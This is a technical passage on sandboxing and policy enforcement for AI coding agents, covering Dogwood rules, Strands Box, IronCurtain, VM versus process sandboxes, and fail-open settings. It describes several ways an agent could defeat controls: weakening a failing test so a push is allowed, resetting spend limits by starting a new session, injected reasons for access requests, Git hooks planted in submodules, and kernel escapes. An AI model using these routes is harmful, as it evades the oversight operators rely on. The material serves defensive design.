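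The rule below would let Dana's agent push only after a successful test run. It follows the pattern of an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, but the action names are made up.

```text
permit (principal, action == Shop::Action::"git_push", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Shop::Action::"run_tests"::response{
        output.passed: true
    }
};
```

With `formerly within 1h`, Dogwood looks for a matching event in the past hour. `response` means the earlier call finished, and `output.passed` refers to its result.

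Under this rule, the agent could pass the tests, change the code and push the untested version. AWS's example is stricter, because it permits a share sale only if an earlier approval covered the same stock and the same number of shares. In a second example, AWS permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. Dana could use another Dogwood operator, `since within`, which checks that a condition has held since an earlier event, to require that the agent hasn't edited the code since the tests passed. Even then, the rule would establish only that the test tool reported success, so an agent could satisfy it by weakening a failing test.

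### Four exits and one history in Strands Box

Dogwood can only judge actions that reach it. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, uses Seatbelt to stop the agent from acting by any other route. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for code the agent writes
- a broker for calls to MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic

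All four get decisions from the same Dogwood engine and write to the same event history. The engine refuses any action it checks unless a rule permits it. Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, says the operating-system sandbox is there so that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box." Strands Box is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon, and AWS plans a Linux version.

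The shared history lets a rule link actions taken through different tools. An operator can block outbound web requests once the agent has read a file from a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. Separate access controls on each tool can't do this, because each control would have information only about its own tool's actions.

An interpreter can also check what a command does, as well as its text. Strands Agents publishes a separate tool, Strands Shell, that contains its own versions of `grep`, `curl`, `find` and dozens of other commands. It runs these commands itself, without starting any program on the host, and the agent can access only the folders that the developer has attached.

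In AWS's walkthrough, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. The table shows what happens if it tries to post five times, assuming that the rule counts the new post along with the earlier ones, as AWS says Dogwood rules do in its hosted service.

| Time | Earlier posts in the last ten minutes | Count with the new post | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
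| 10:00 | None | 1 | Allowed |
| 10:02 | 10:00 | 2 | Allowed |
| 10:04 | 10:00, 10:02 | 3 | Allowed |
| 10:06 | 10:00, 10:02, 10:04 | 4 | Refused |
| 10:13 | 10:04 | 2 | Allowed |

At 10:06 the agent receives an HTTP 403, the standard code for a forbidden request, with the name of the rule. It can then wait instead of looking for another way to post. If the rule also counted the refused attempt, the count would reach 3 at 10:13 and the rule would still allow the post. But an agent that retried every few seconds could then keep itself over the limit indefinitely.

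If the agent can also post through an MCP server for Slack, those posts pass through the broker as tool calls. The operator would probably have to write the limit to cover both routes.

### Parallel calls and new sessions

Agents often make several tool calls at once, and a limit that works for one call at a time can then fail. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of three transfers of $2,000 under a limit of $5,000. All three requests arrive before any transfer has finished. The limit fails if the rule adds up responses, which exist only for finished transfers, instead of requests.

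| Transfer | Rule that adds up responses | Rule that adds up requests |
|---|---|---|
| First | Total $0, allowed | Total $2,000, allowed |
| Second | Total $0, allowed | Total $4,000, allowed |
| Third | Total $0, allowed | Total $6,000, refused |

A limit on transfers has to count requests, even though requests for transfers that later fail may use up part of it.

A rule about the order of actions has to check for the response to the earlier tool call, because a request to run the tests shows only that the agent asked for them. The agent also has to wait for the test run to end before it pushes, since the history doesn't contain the result until then. If a policy refuses the test run, AWS's hosted service records an error, which the rule ignores.

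That hosted service is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents on AWS's servers and applies Dogwood rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to its documentation, AgentCore checks a rule against the history of the current session only, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. This matters for a rule such as "spend at most $100 a day", one of Brooker's examples for Strands Box. An agent that could choose its own ID could start a new session and spend another $100, so the harness has to set the ID and prevent the agent from changing it.

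A rule in AgentCore can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so it can't enforce a weekly or monthly budget. This is a rolling window, but InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add limits tied to fixed times, such as a budget that resets at midnight. When an administrator adds or changes a rule that depends on earlier actions, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty record and a full budget. Strands Box may handle sessions differently. For spending, a limit set with the payment provider is safer because it covers every session and every agent that uses the account.

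The history also needs protection, because an agent that could delete an event could remove a payment from the total. According to InfoQ, AWS's notes on Dogwood require trusted timestamps, authenticated events and storage that survives a crash, and they warn that records of tool calls contain sensitive data.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The MCP broker receives the name and arguments of each tool the agent tries to call. It can refuse the call, but it doesn't control what the MCP server does with a call it lets through. Many local servers run on the host with the user's permissions. Cowork's local servers now run this way because some of them must work with other local programs.

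Suppose Dana installs a server that offers a tool called `monthly_sales`. A broker could limit the agent to ten calls a day and to the current year's sales. If the server is malicious or has a serious bug, it can still read her SSH key while it prepares the report, and the event history would show one permitted call. To limit the server itself, Dana would have to run it in its own sandbox or under its own restricted account.

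IronCurtain, an experimental project by the security engineer Niels Provos, sends everything an agent does through such a broker. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes how the agent writes TypeScript that runs in an isolated environment. Each function the code calls becomes an MCP tool call, sent to a trusted proxy outside that environment. The proxy allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. The servers that handle files and Git sit behind the proxy, so the agent has no direct access to the user's files or credentials.

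The proxy first applies fixed rules. It always refuses access to its own policy and audit logs, allows paths inside the sandbox and rejects tools it doesn't know. It then applies rules that a language model has compiled from the user's plain-English instructions. The proxy checks each argument separately and applies the strictest result. If the agent tries to copy a file from a permitted folder to a shared drive that needs approval, the whole copy needs approval. The servers behind the proxy remain trusted software. Provos calls the project an early research effort.

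A network gateway also covers only the traffic that passes through it. AWS states this limit explicitly for AgentCore. If a request passes through a company's own servers, those servers must forward a token so that AgentCore can link the request to its session. AgentCore also cannot make this link when the tools run in a different AWS account or region. A recent change to MCP makes it a little easier for a gateway to identify which tool an agent is calling. According to InfoQ, the 28 July 2026 version of the specification requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header.

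### What AWS concedes about Strands Box

Brooker admits that Strands Box requires trusting more code than other sandboxes do. It includes two interpreters and several components that intercept network protocols, all of which process input that a hostile agent may have written. AWS wrote this code in Rust and tested it with fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. Brooker still says that more code means more chances for bugs, and that a bug here could let an agent bypass the policy. If the agent remained confined by Seatbelt, those restrictions would limit the damage. But they contain no record of earlier actions, so rules about spending or the order of steps would no longer be enforced.

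A second drawback is that the policy engine doesn't check all file access. Users can give the agent direct access to a folder by listing it in a settings file called `box.toml`. The operating system enforces the boundary around the folder, but reads and writes inside it never reach the policy engine or its history. If users want a rule to cover a file, AWS advises them to leave the file off this list so that the agent has to access it through an interpreter.

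This means Dana may have to choose between her usual tools and a stricter rule about pushing tested code. If she grants the agent direct access to the project, the engine doesn't record the agent's edits, so it can't block a push when the code has changed since the last test run. If she doesn't, the engine can record the edits, but tools such as compilers normally open files through the kernel and may not work through an interpreter.

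Unrecorded writes can also have effects outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that changes the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats code. Git usually ignores the folder that contains it, so the change may not show up in a review. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered copy runs outside the sandbox. In Strands Box, a direct grant on the project would also keep the change out of the event history.

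Brooker also acknowledges that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but he says that leading coding agents already write them well and that AWS supplies a skill for this purpose. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar tool that turns a written description into a rule. Someone still has to confirm that the rule means what the description says, and a developer who can't read the language is in much the same position as one who approves a long shell command without understanding it. AgentCore helps somewhat with a mode that only logs what a rule would have decided, so that the team can compare the log with what they intended before they enforce the rule.

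### What Greenlight can prove

AWS Greenlight, a service in preview, is meant to find mistakes in the rules themselves. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes a process in which a company chooses materials such as procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to work out mathematically what follows from the rules, flagging conflicts and finding ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to access. Before accepting a change, people see which recorded calls it would block. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box, which enforce them outside the harness.

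Suppose a shop never wants its agent to refund more than $500. One rule permits refunds up to that amount, and another, written for a different team, permits any action on orders from premium customers. The second rule therefore permits a $900 refund on a premium order, but a tester who tried only ordinary orders would miss this. Automated reasoning can find it because it covers every combination of amount and customer that the rules can describe. If it finds no such case, it has proved that the rules never permit a refund over $500.

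Such a proof depends on its assumptions. If the refund tool counts in cents and the rule's author assumed dollars, the proof still holds but the limit is wrong. The proof doesn't show that the rules match what the company wants, that an MCP server behaves as described or that the enforcement code has no bugs. It also doesn't show that permitted actions are harmless. For example, two $400 refunds on the same order would each satisfy the $500 rule.

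Only a rule that takes earlier actions into account can stop the second refund, and the two AWS products don't work well together for such rules. InfoQ reported in August that Cedar's automated reasoning tools don't support Dogwood's conditions about earlier events, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Greenlight can send rules to Strands Box, which enforces these conditions, but Greenlight's proofs may not cover them. These rules most need checking because they are hard to read and sensitive to timing, yet teams may have to rely on ordinary tests.

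### How an agent asks for more access

Even carefully written rules will sometimes block access that an agent needs. According to Zed, the agent in its editor can ask the user for access to particular hosts or any host, for permission to write to particular folders or to make nearly all file writes, or to run a command without a sandbox. The user can grant the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed saves permanent grants in its settings file, and later actions can use them without asking again.

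When the agent requests access to a folder or host, it has to give a reason, which Zed shows the user in the prompt. This tells the user more than a raw command does, but a model following injected instructions can write a convincing reason. Anthropic therefore hides such prose from its auto mode classifier, while Zed asks a person to judge it. The requested folder or host is better evidence, since the sandbox will enforce exactly that. Zed advises users to refuse a broad request and ask the agent for a narrower one.

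Granting an agent more access can undo much of the sandbox's protection. Zed warns that if the user approves write access to the home folder, the sandbox will not stop the agent from adding a malicious key to the SSH folder there. Technical limits can also lead users to grant wider access than they intended. When the user approves a single host, traffic goes through a web proxy, and tools that don't use the proxy, such as SSH, may still fail. The user then has to use another method, such as an HTTPS address for the Git server, or remove more of the sandbox's restrictions.

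Zed blocks sandboxed commands from writing to the project's Git data, even if the user approves writes to the folder that contains it or to all folders. To change that data, the agent has to run a command outside the sandbox, which needs separate approval. But the ban covers only the project's existing Git data. An agent can create a submodule, a second repository inside the project, and control its Git settings. Those settings can make Git run a program when the user next works in a normal terminal, and some shell prompts run Git each time they appear.

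## Process sandbox or virtual machine: costs and choice

Rules on files, network access and tool calls can run on top of a process sandbox or inside a virtual machine, so the choice between the two depends mostly on how much overhead each adds and what each leaves exposed. Start-up time is the easiest overhead to measure, and it matters most when an agent runs many short commands.

### Sandlock's measurements

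Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock, their own tool, on a modest machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They measured start-up time by running `/bin/echo`, which prints a line of text and exits, so nearly all the time goes into preparing the sandbox. The median of 20 runs was about 6 ms, including about 5 ms added by Sandlock. Docker took about 260 ms, roughly 44 times as long.

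The throughput test sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The table gives medians of five runs.

| Redis test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
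| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |

In the Redis test, the differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the noise. But Redis works mostly in memory, and the test used Sandlock's default static rules, which the kernel mostly enforces without the supervisor. Other rules add more overhead. If a policy names particular hosts, the supervisor has to handle each message a program sends, which raised the time for a short exchange between two sandboxed programs from 20 to 55 microseconds. That hardly matters beside a model call that takes seconds. Copy-on-write could slow `cargo build` more, because by default it sends file operations through the supervisor and a compiler opens many files, but Wang and Zheng give no timings for builds.

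Their paper also lists start-up times of about 30 ms for bubblewrap and the similar tool firejail, 100 ms for Firecracker, 200 ms for gVisor and 300 ms for rootless Docker, which runs without administrator rights. Wang and Zheng measured only Sandlock, ordinary Docker and the machine with no sandbox. They describe no test and cite no source for the other four figures, so these are only rough guides.

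### A task of 60 commands

Suppose an agent runs 60 commands during a task. The harness can create a new sandbox for each command or keep one open for the whole task.

| Setup | Time per start | Total start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| New Sandlock sandbox for each command | 6 ms, measured | 0.36 s |
| New bubblewrap sandbox for each command | 30 ms, no source given | 1.8 s |
| New Firecracker microVM for each command | 100 ms, no source given | 6 s |
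| New gVisor sandbox for each command | 200 ms, no source given | 12 s |
| New ordinary Docker container for each command | About 264 ms, from the measured ratio | 16 s |
| New rootless Docker container for each command | 300 ms, no source given | 18 s |
| One rootless Docker container kept open | 300 ms, no source given | 0.3 s |

A developer would notice an extra 18 seconds in a task that otherwise takes a minute or two. A container that stays open adds no more start-up time than Sandlock. The last row leaves out the small delay in passing each command to the open container, but start-up time is still a weak reason to avoid containers and virtual machines that last a whole session.

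Using a new sandbox for each command also lets each command have its own rules. A background process that one command leaves behind can't interfere with the next, and files and secrets don't build up as they can in a sandbox that stays open.

### Loading packages

Creating the boundary often takes less time than installing the software a sandbox needs. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose image was not yet on the machine and whose code needed three large Python packages. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of those seconds, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1.

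The Readie system reduces this delay with snapshots. It starts a sandbox, loads a set of packages and saves the contents of memory. When an agent sends a script, Readie restores the most suitable snapshot, loads any missing packages and runs the script. Agents often don't know in advance which packages they will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent used new packages after its first step. Readie therefore plans its snapshots from 15,299 earlier scripts, using a small set intended to cover most requests.

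To choose a snapshot, Readie estimates the start-up time:

```text
start-up time (s) = 0.32
                  + 0.0031 × size of the snapshot in MB
                  + time to load the missing packages
```

Creating the sandbox takes a fixed 0.32 seconds, which Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from 50 test restores. Including that time, restoring a 32 MB snapshot with four common data packages would take about 0.42 seconds. If the script also needs XGBoost, a machine-learning package that takes 0.7 seconds to load, the total is about 1.1 seconds. A larger snapshot that already contains XGBoost would be faster only if it were less than about 226 MB bigger, because each extra megabyte takes time to restore.

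Sivaraman and colleagues compared Readie with three common methods on 1,535 scripts, allowing each method 15 GB of storage.

| Method | Total start-up time | Average per script | Start-up and running the scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages for every script | 7.31 hours | 17.1 s | 9.85 hours |
| One large image with common packages | 2.07 hours | 4.9 s | 4.73 hours |
| A separate snapshot for each set of packages | 0.98 hours | 2.3 s | 3.88 hours |
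| Readie, with 33 shared snapshots | 0.33 hours | 0.8 s | 2.96 hours |

Readie cut start-up time by factors of 22, 6.3 and 3 compared with the other methods. Separate snapshots were slower mainly because they total 279 GB, so most had to be fetched from remote storage. Readie's average start-up time rose to 1.86 seconds on scripts that a different agent generated without access to Readie's planning data, but this was still half the average for separate snapshots.

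On three agent benchmarks, Readie cut start-up time by a factor of 9.1, but cut start-up and execution time together by a factor of only 1.3. Sivaraman and colleagues replayed code that an agent had written earlier, so these times leave out the wait for the model, and a user would see a smaller improvement.

Readie's developers ran these tests themselves, on a server with 96 processor cores and 1 TB of memory. Readie runs Python scripts in gVisor and doesn't share the host's file system, so it suits a hosted data-analysis service better than a developer's local project. It doesn't create sandboxes any faster. Creating 60 of them at 0.32 seconds each would still take 19 seconds, even before they load anything. Readie avoids this delay by keeping a sandbox open for later requests from the same session.

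### Exposure to host-kernel flaws

A process sandbox relies on the host's kernel, so a single kernel bug can defeat it. Red Hat (2026) tested this by running the same coding agent in three setups on OpenShift, its Kubernetes platform. The first used only Kata Containers, which gives each pod a virtual machine. The second used only OpenShell's policy controls, and the third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

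| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel | Blocked | Host compromised | Blocked |

For the data theft, Red Hat ran the command directly in each pod, assuming the model's own defences had already failed. Kata let the data out because it has no rules about where a program may connect. The other attack used CVE-2026-31431, a known flaw that lets an ordinary process corrupt files the kernel holds in memory. With only OpenShell, the proxy and supervisor shared the agent's kernel, so the attack could have altered the enforcement software too.

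Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, picked one attack to suit each protection. The test shows that the two protections cover different failures, but not how often either failure happens. A patched kernel would also have stopped the kernel exploit, though patching can't protect against a flaw nobody has reported yet.

That risk may grow as models improve. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute with models up to Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The models got further through a simulated attack on a company network when testers gave them more computing time, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps. The tests didn't measure sandbox escapes, but they weaken the assumption that only a skilled human attacker would look for a kernel bug.

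### How old is the engine?

A virtual machine or user-space kernel protects the host only while its own software is secure. In a May 2026 preprint, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three microVM products, gVisor and one container product, but no process sandbox. They looked at how quickly security fixes reached each product's engine, the component that isolates the code.

| Product | Engine | Published flaws, May 2024 to May 2026 | Possible escapes among them | How the product updates its engine |
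|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, a microVM | 2 | 1 | Last update was in February 2025, at least 471 days earlier |
| e2b, self-hosted | Firecracker, a microVM | 2 | 2 | Default version had not changed for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun, a microVM | 0 | 0 | Every one to three months |
| gVisor | Its own user-space kernel | 3 | 0 | The product and the engine are the same software |
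| Daytona | runc, for containers | 4 | 4 | Follows Docker's releases, which include the fixes |

When researchers and engine developers coordinated the announcement of a flaw, the fix was typically available the same day. The delays came from products that kept using an old version of the engine. Customers of e2b's hosted service can't tell which version they are getting. The installation method also affects whether users get a fix. Daytona's standard installation includes fixes for three runc flaws from November 2025, but Ubuntu declined to add them to its own copy of runc, so anyone who installs that copy instead won't get them.

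The age of an engine doesn't equal the time a product was vulnerable, because a new flaw may not affect an old version. The absence of known flaws in libkrun is also weak evidence of safety. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing programme for it and no academic study of it, so bugs may have gone unnoticed.

Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws. Many affect drivers or features that a given machine never uses, so the number can't be compared directly with the counts in the table. Kernel flaws matter most for ordinary containers and process sandboxes, which share the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the kinds of system call each engine made to the host while running a small data-analysis script. The microVM engines used 8 to 25 kinds, gVisor used 41, and Daytona's container runtime used 62.

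A product's settings can matter as much as its type of engine. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default system call filter and AppArmor profile. A customer who knows only that Daytona uses Docker containers might expect both protections to be on.

Process sandboxes avoid one kind of patching delay. Daniel Vaughan's *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* points out that Codex relies on Landlock and Seatbelt, which receive fixes through operating system updates. The developer still has to install those updates, and the code that turns the policy into rules needs separate updates.

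### Tools, memory and installation rights

A process sandbox lets the agent use the compilers, libraries and settings already on the developer's machine, while a virtual machine needs its own copies. A Linux guest also can't test a native Mac application. Sharing files with a virtual machine takes more planning too. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a virtual machine for coding agents that handles the repository much like Docker's clone mode. This protects the original, but the developer then has to fetch the agent's changes.

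A virtual machine's memory use depends on what runs inside it. According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, the Firecracker project reports an overhead of less than 5 MiB per microVM and a start rate of up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. The guest's kernel and programs use additional memory. On an 8 GB laptop, two guests that each filled a 3 GB allocation would leave 2 GB for everything else. Readie could give each sandbox 8 GB because it ran on a much larger server.

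One advantage of a fixed allocation is that a runaway build in a guest can't use more memory than the guest has. Commands in a process sandbox use the host's memory, so the harness needs cgroups or a supervisor to limit how much they use.

Both process sandboxes and virtual machines sometimes require administrator rights. On Linux, Firecracker needs access to KVM, the kernel's interface for hardware virtualization, which a locked-down computer or a rented server may not provide. Sandlock needs no administrator rights but requires a recent kernel. Rootless Docker needs user namespaces and some prior configuration. The stronger version of Codex's Windows sandbox needs an administrator to set it up.

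### GPU work

Graphics processors (GPUs) make virtual machines harder to use on a personal computer. The usual method, called passthrough, assigns the physical GPU to the guest, which is inconvenient if the user needs the same GPU. Some data-centre GPUs can be divided among several guests, but Winninger notes that the consumer RTX 4090 in his laptop does not support this.

Winninger therefore uses a virtual machine for most work and a container for jobs where both the user and the agent need the GPU. The container runs under a restricted account that can use the GPU only during the session. It isolates the agent less strongly than the virtual machine, but the network rules are the same because both send outbound traffic through the same proxy. Winninger accepts the risk that an attacker could escape from the container by taking over the GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel.

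He rejected gVisor for this purpose because he considers its GPU support experimental and slow to keep up with new driver versions. His setup is a prototype, and his paper doesn't test how well either boundary resists attack. The paper is most useful as a record of which options were practical on one developer's machine.

Large organisations have more choices, because an operator with many GPUs can assign some to virtual machines without taking away the one that runs a user's screen. Superuser, published by the OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the Kata project, presents Kata Containers as a way to run each container inside a virtual machine on large GPU clusters.

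### What security software can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It watches for suspicious programs, file changes and connections, and can alert a security team during an attack. Commands in a process sandbox run as ordinary processes on the host, so EDR software can observe them.

A virtual machine hides most of this activity. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor what happened inside the virtual machine. The software could detect only a hypervisor process, because the boundary that contains the agent also blocks inspection from the host. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. It advises other developers to expect security teams to ask the same question early.

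This can determine the choice for a company that must monitor every computer to meet legal or contractual obligations. The company could install a second monitor inside the guest, but an agent with administrator rights there might be able to switch it off. Network traffic is easier to monitor because it has to leave the guest, and a proxy on the host can record each connection.

### The case for a separate kernel

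NVIDIA's Red Team favours virtual machines because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, and that code could directly target a flaw in a kernel shared with the host. The team considers gVisor better than sharing the kernel but possibly weaker than full virtualization.

It also says that the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with the time model calls take. The Airlock tests support this, since the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. Even so, the Red Team lists a separate kernel as a recommended control, not a mandatory one.

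Developers of virtual machine software make a similar argument. Xu Wang, a co-founder of Kata Containers, told Superuser that code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox because nobody can guarantee its safety. He compared it to customers' code on public clouds, which providers can't vouch for either. Another speaker in the same article said agents that only summarise text or do calculations may be fine in ordinary containers, but those with real-world side effects need a stronger boundary.

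Whether an agent runs unchecked code is a better test for choosing between a process sandbox and a virtual machine than whether it has side effects. Unchecked code could attack the kernel even if the task is only a calculation. Side effects are a poor test because a virtual machine does not stop an agent from sending an email or making a payment through a service it is allowed to use.

### The case for a process sandbox

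Wang and Zheng favor process sandboxes for their convenience to developers. They too recommend microVMs for code from hostile customers, so they don't really disagree with NVIDIA's Red Team about how strong the boundary is.

Another argument is that an agent in a virtual machine still holds any keys its user gave it. Red Hat's test using only Kata shows that such secrets can leak easily.

The argument is correct, but it isn't a reason to choose a process sandbox over a virtual machine, because the same keys would be just as exposed in either. A virtual machine may even have the safer default policy, since it normally contains only the files the user shares with it, while the process sandboxes in the main coding agents leave most of the disk readable.

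### Matching the boundary to the user

Anthropic chooses a boundary partly based on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do. A developer can probably tell that `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders, but many office workers can't. Claude Code therefore uses a process sandbox and lets the user approve exceptions, while Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine. Anthropic considers it a failure to slow experts down unnecessarily or to rely on the judgement of people who can't read the commands.

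The weakness of this approach is that people who can judge a command may not read it, as Anthropic's own experiment with approval prompts showed. A developer who approves everything provides little more oversight than an office worker who can't understand the prompt, so the choice should also depend on how closely someone will watch the agent. Anthropic accepts this for unattended work and publishes a container configuration for running Claude Code without approval of each action, on the grounds that a tight boundary allows less supervision.

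### Choosing a backend

The start-up figures come from different machines and workloads, and most of the differences are small if the sandbox stays open. The choice usually depends more on whose code runs in the sandbox, who watches it and which tools or hardware it needs. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Red Hat did, by running the session in a virtual machine and applying policy rules to the commands inside. The table lists a suggested starting point for each of four common situations.

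| Situation | Suggested backend | Main reason | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's laptop | A process sandbox for supervised work, or a microVM for untrusted repositories and unattended runs | Commands start quickly and can use the installed tools | Rules that block reads of keys, and prompt operating system updates |
| A non-technical user's desktop | A virtual machine that is always on | The user can't be expected to judge shell commands | Few shared folders, backups, and logs for the company's security team |
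| A service with many customers | A microVM or gVisor, with a new sandbox for each session | Customers' code shouldn't share the host's kernel directly | A recent engine, network rules, and snapshots if start-up is slow |
| A GPU job | A restricted container on a personal computer, or Kata Containers in a cluster | Passthrough is awkward when the user needs the same GPU | An egress proxy, as few secrets as possible, and an up-to-date GPU driver |

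## Checking that the sandbox is on and covers everything

Even a well-chosen backend protects the developer only if it is running when the agent acts and the agent's actions pass through it. Some products keep running the agent without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start, and some sandboxes cover shell commands but not the other ways an agent can act. The agent works normally in both cases, so the developer may not notice the missing protection.

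### Failing open and failing closed

Claude Code fails open by default. If the user has turned the sandbox on but a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, or the platform doesn't support the sandbox, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without protection. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes it fail closed, so that Claude Code refuses to start. Anthropic intends this for organisations that treat the sandbox as a security requirement, and recommends that administrators combine it with two other settings. The version below also blocks reads of two folders that often hold credentials:

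```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude Code from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. If an administrator delivers these settings centrally, developers can't reverse the three true-or-false values. They can still add commands to the `excludedCommands` list, which administrators can't lock, and those commands always run outside the sandbox. The settings also stop Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where it has no sandbox, so a company with Windows computers has to handle those computers separately.

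GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, has a similar default. Its agents carry out tasks called flows, many of which run as jobs on a server called a runner. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that these jobs use `srt`, Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. The job's system image must contain `srt`, and the job must have permission to create user and mount namespaces. Otherwise the flow runs without the sandbox and the job log shows a warning. The project's and administrator's network rules then have no effect, and the flow can contact any destination the runner can reach.

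Switching to a hardened image can disable the sandbox. GitLab's default image runs as root, but GitLab also offers a hardened image that runs as an ordinary user. With the hardened image, the runner's host has to let ordinary users create namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict. A team that switched images without checking the host could lose the sandbox, and the only sign would be a line in the log.

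GitLab fails open so that flows keep working when the sandbox can't start, but it acknowledges that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected." The warning in GitLab's job log is less useful than the one in Claude Code, because a developer at a terminal may see Claude Code's warning, while few people read the log of a job that succeeded.

Since version 19.6, administrators and owners of top-level groups have been able to select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With this setting on, a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable, with an error that ends "refusing to run because the sandbox is required". The setting applies to every project in the group, and a project can't turn it off in its own configuration file.

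GitLab says this requirement can't guarantee isolation in projects that use a custom image or a set-up script. The requirement checks for the `srt` command inside the job, but these projects control which program has that name. A firewall on the runner's host, or a Kubernetes network policy for the job, is a useful second limit because it still applies when the sandbox doesn't.

### What a per-command sandbox leaves outside

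Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps each shell command, so some parts of a session run outside it, on the host. The table shows which parts, according to Anthropic.

| Part of the session | Inside the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the processes they start | Yes | The sandbox's file and network rules |
| Shell commands from subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) | Yes | The same rules |
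| Built-in tools that read and edit files | No | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Hooks | No | The user's account |
| Local MCP servers | No | The user's account, though permission rules control which tools the agent may call |
| Control of the screen and other applications | No | A permission prompt for each application |
| The harness | No | The user's account |

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in file tools. If a user adds `~/.ssh` to the sandbox's `denyRead` list, `cat` can no longer open the SSH keys there, but the setting doesn't block the built-in Read tool. A `Read` deny rule in the permission settings is a better choice, because Claude Code applies it to the file tool and merges it into the sandbox's own rules.

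The harness is the easiest part to overlook because developers tend to think of it as the protection. In *AI Agent Governance*, a post on Docker's blog, Roy and Narang describe a case from July 2026 in which the harness itself sent the data. A researcher known as Cereblab intercepted traffic from the command-line coding agent Grok Build and found it uploading the project in the background while the agent worked. In a test on a 12 GB repository, Grok Build had sent about 5.1 GiB when the capture ended. The upload included fake secrets that Cereblab had planted. In a follow-up test, it also included files that Cereblab had told the agent not to read, because that instruction went to the model and the harness did the uploading.

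Cereblab reported that the company switched off these uploads on its servers on 13 July. A wider claim, that Grok had uploaded one user's entire home directory, rests on a post the user has since deleted.

A sandbox around each command would not have affected this upload. If the sandbox had enclosed the whole harness, its network rules would have applied, but they might still have allowed the upload. The data went to Google Cloud Storage, and `storage.googleapis.com` is on GitLab's optional list of recommended domains. Docker's default allowlist also covers that address with a wildcard.

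Anthropic says the per-command sandbox is not sufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Developers can instead start Claude Code through `srt`, which puts the harness, file tools, hooks and MCP servers inside one boundary. A container or virtual machine that holds the whole session does the same. Anthropic still describes `srt` as a beta research preview, and wrapping the harness creates some new problems:

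- **The harness needs to write to its own settings folder.** Claude Code stores session data in `~/.claude`, which also contains settings that can define hooks. The user has to allow writes to the folder and then deny them for the configuration files inside it. Otherwise the agent could add a hook that runs unsandboxed in a later session.
- **Protection for new files differs by system.** `srt` blocks writes to Git hooks, shell start-up files and some agent settings in the project. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers a repository that the agent downloads during the session. On Linux it lists the protected files once, at launch, and misses anything the session creates later.
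- **A normal start doesn't prove that the user's rules loaded.** If the default settings file doesn't exist, `srt` starts with its own strict rules, which block the network and nearly all writes. If the file exists but is empty or invalid, `srt` refuses to start.

The second problem is a reason to inspect new repositories and folders after an unattended run on Linux, before opening them with ordinary tools.

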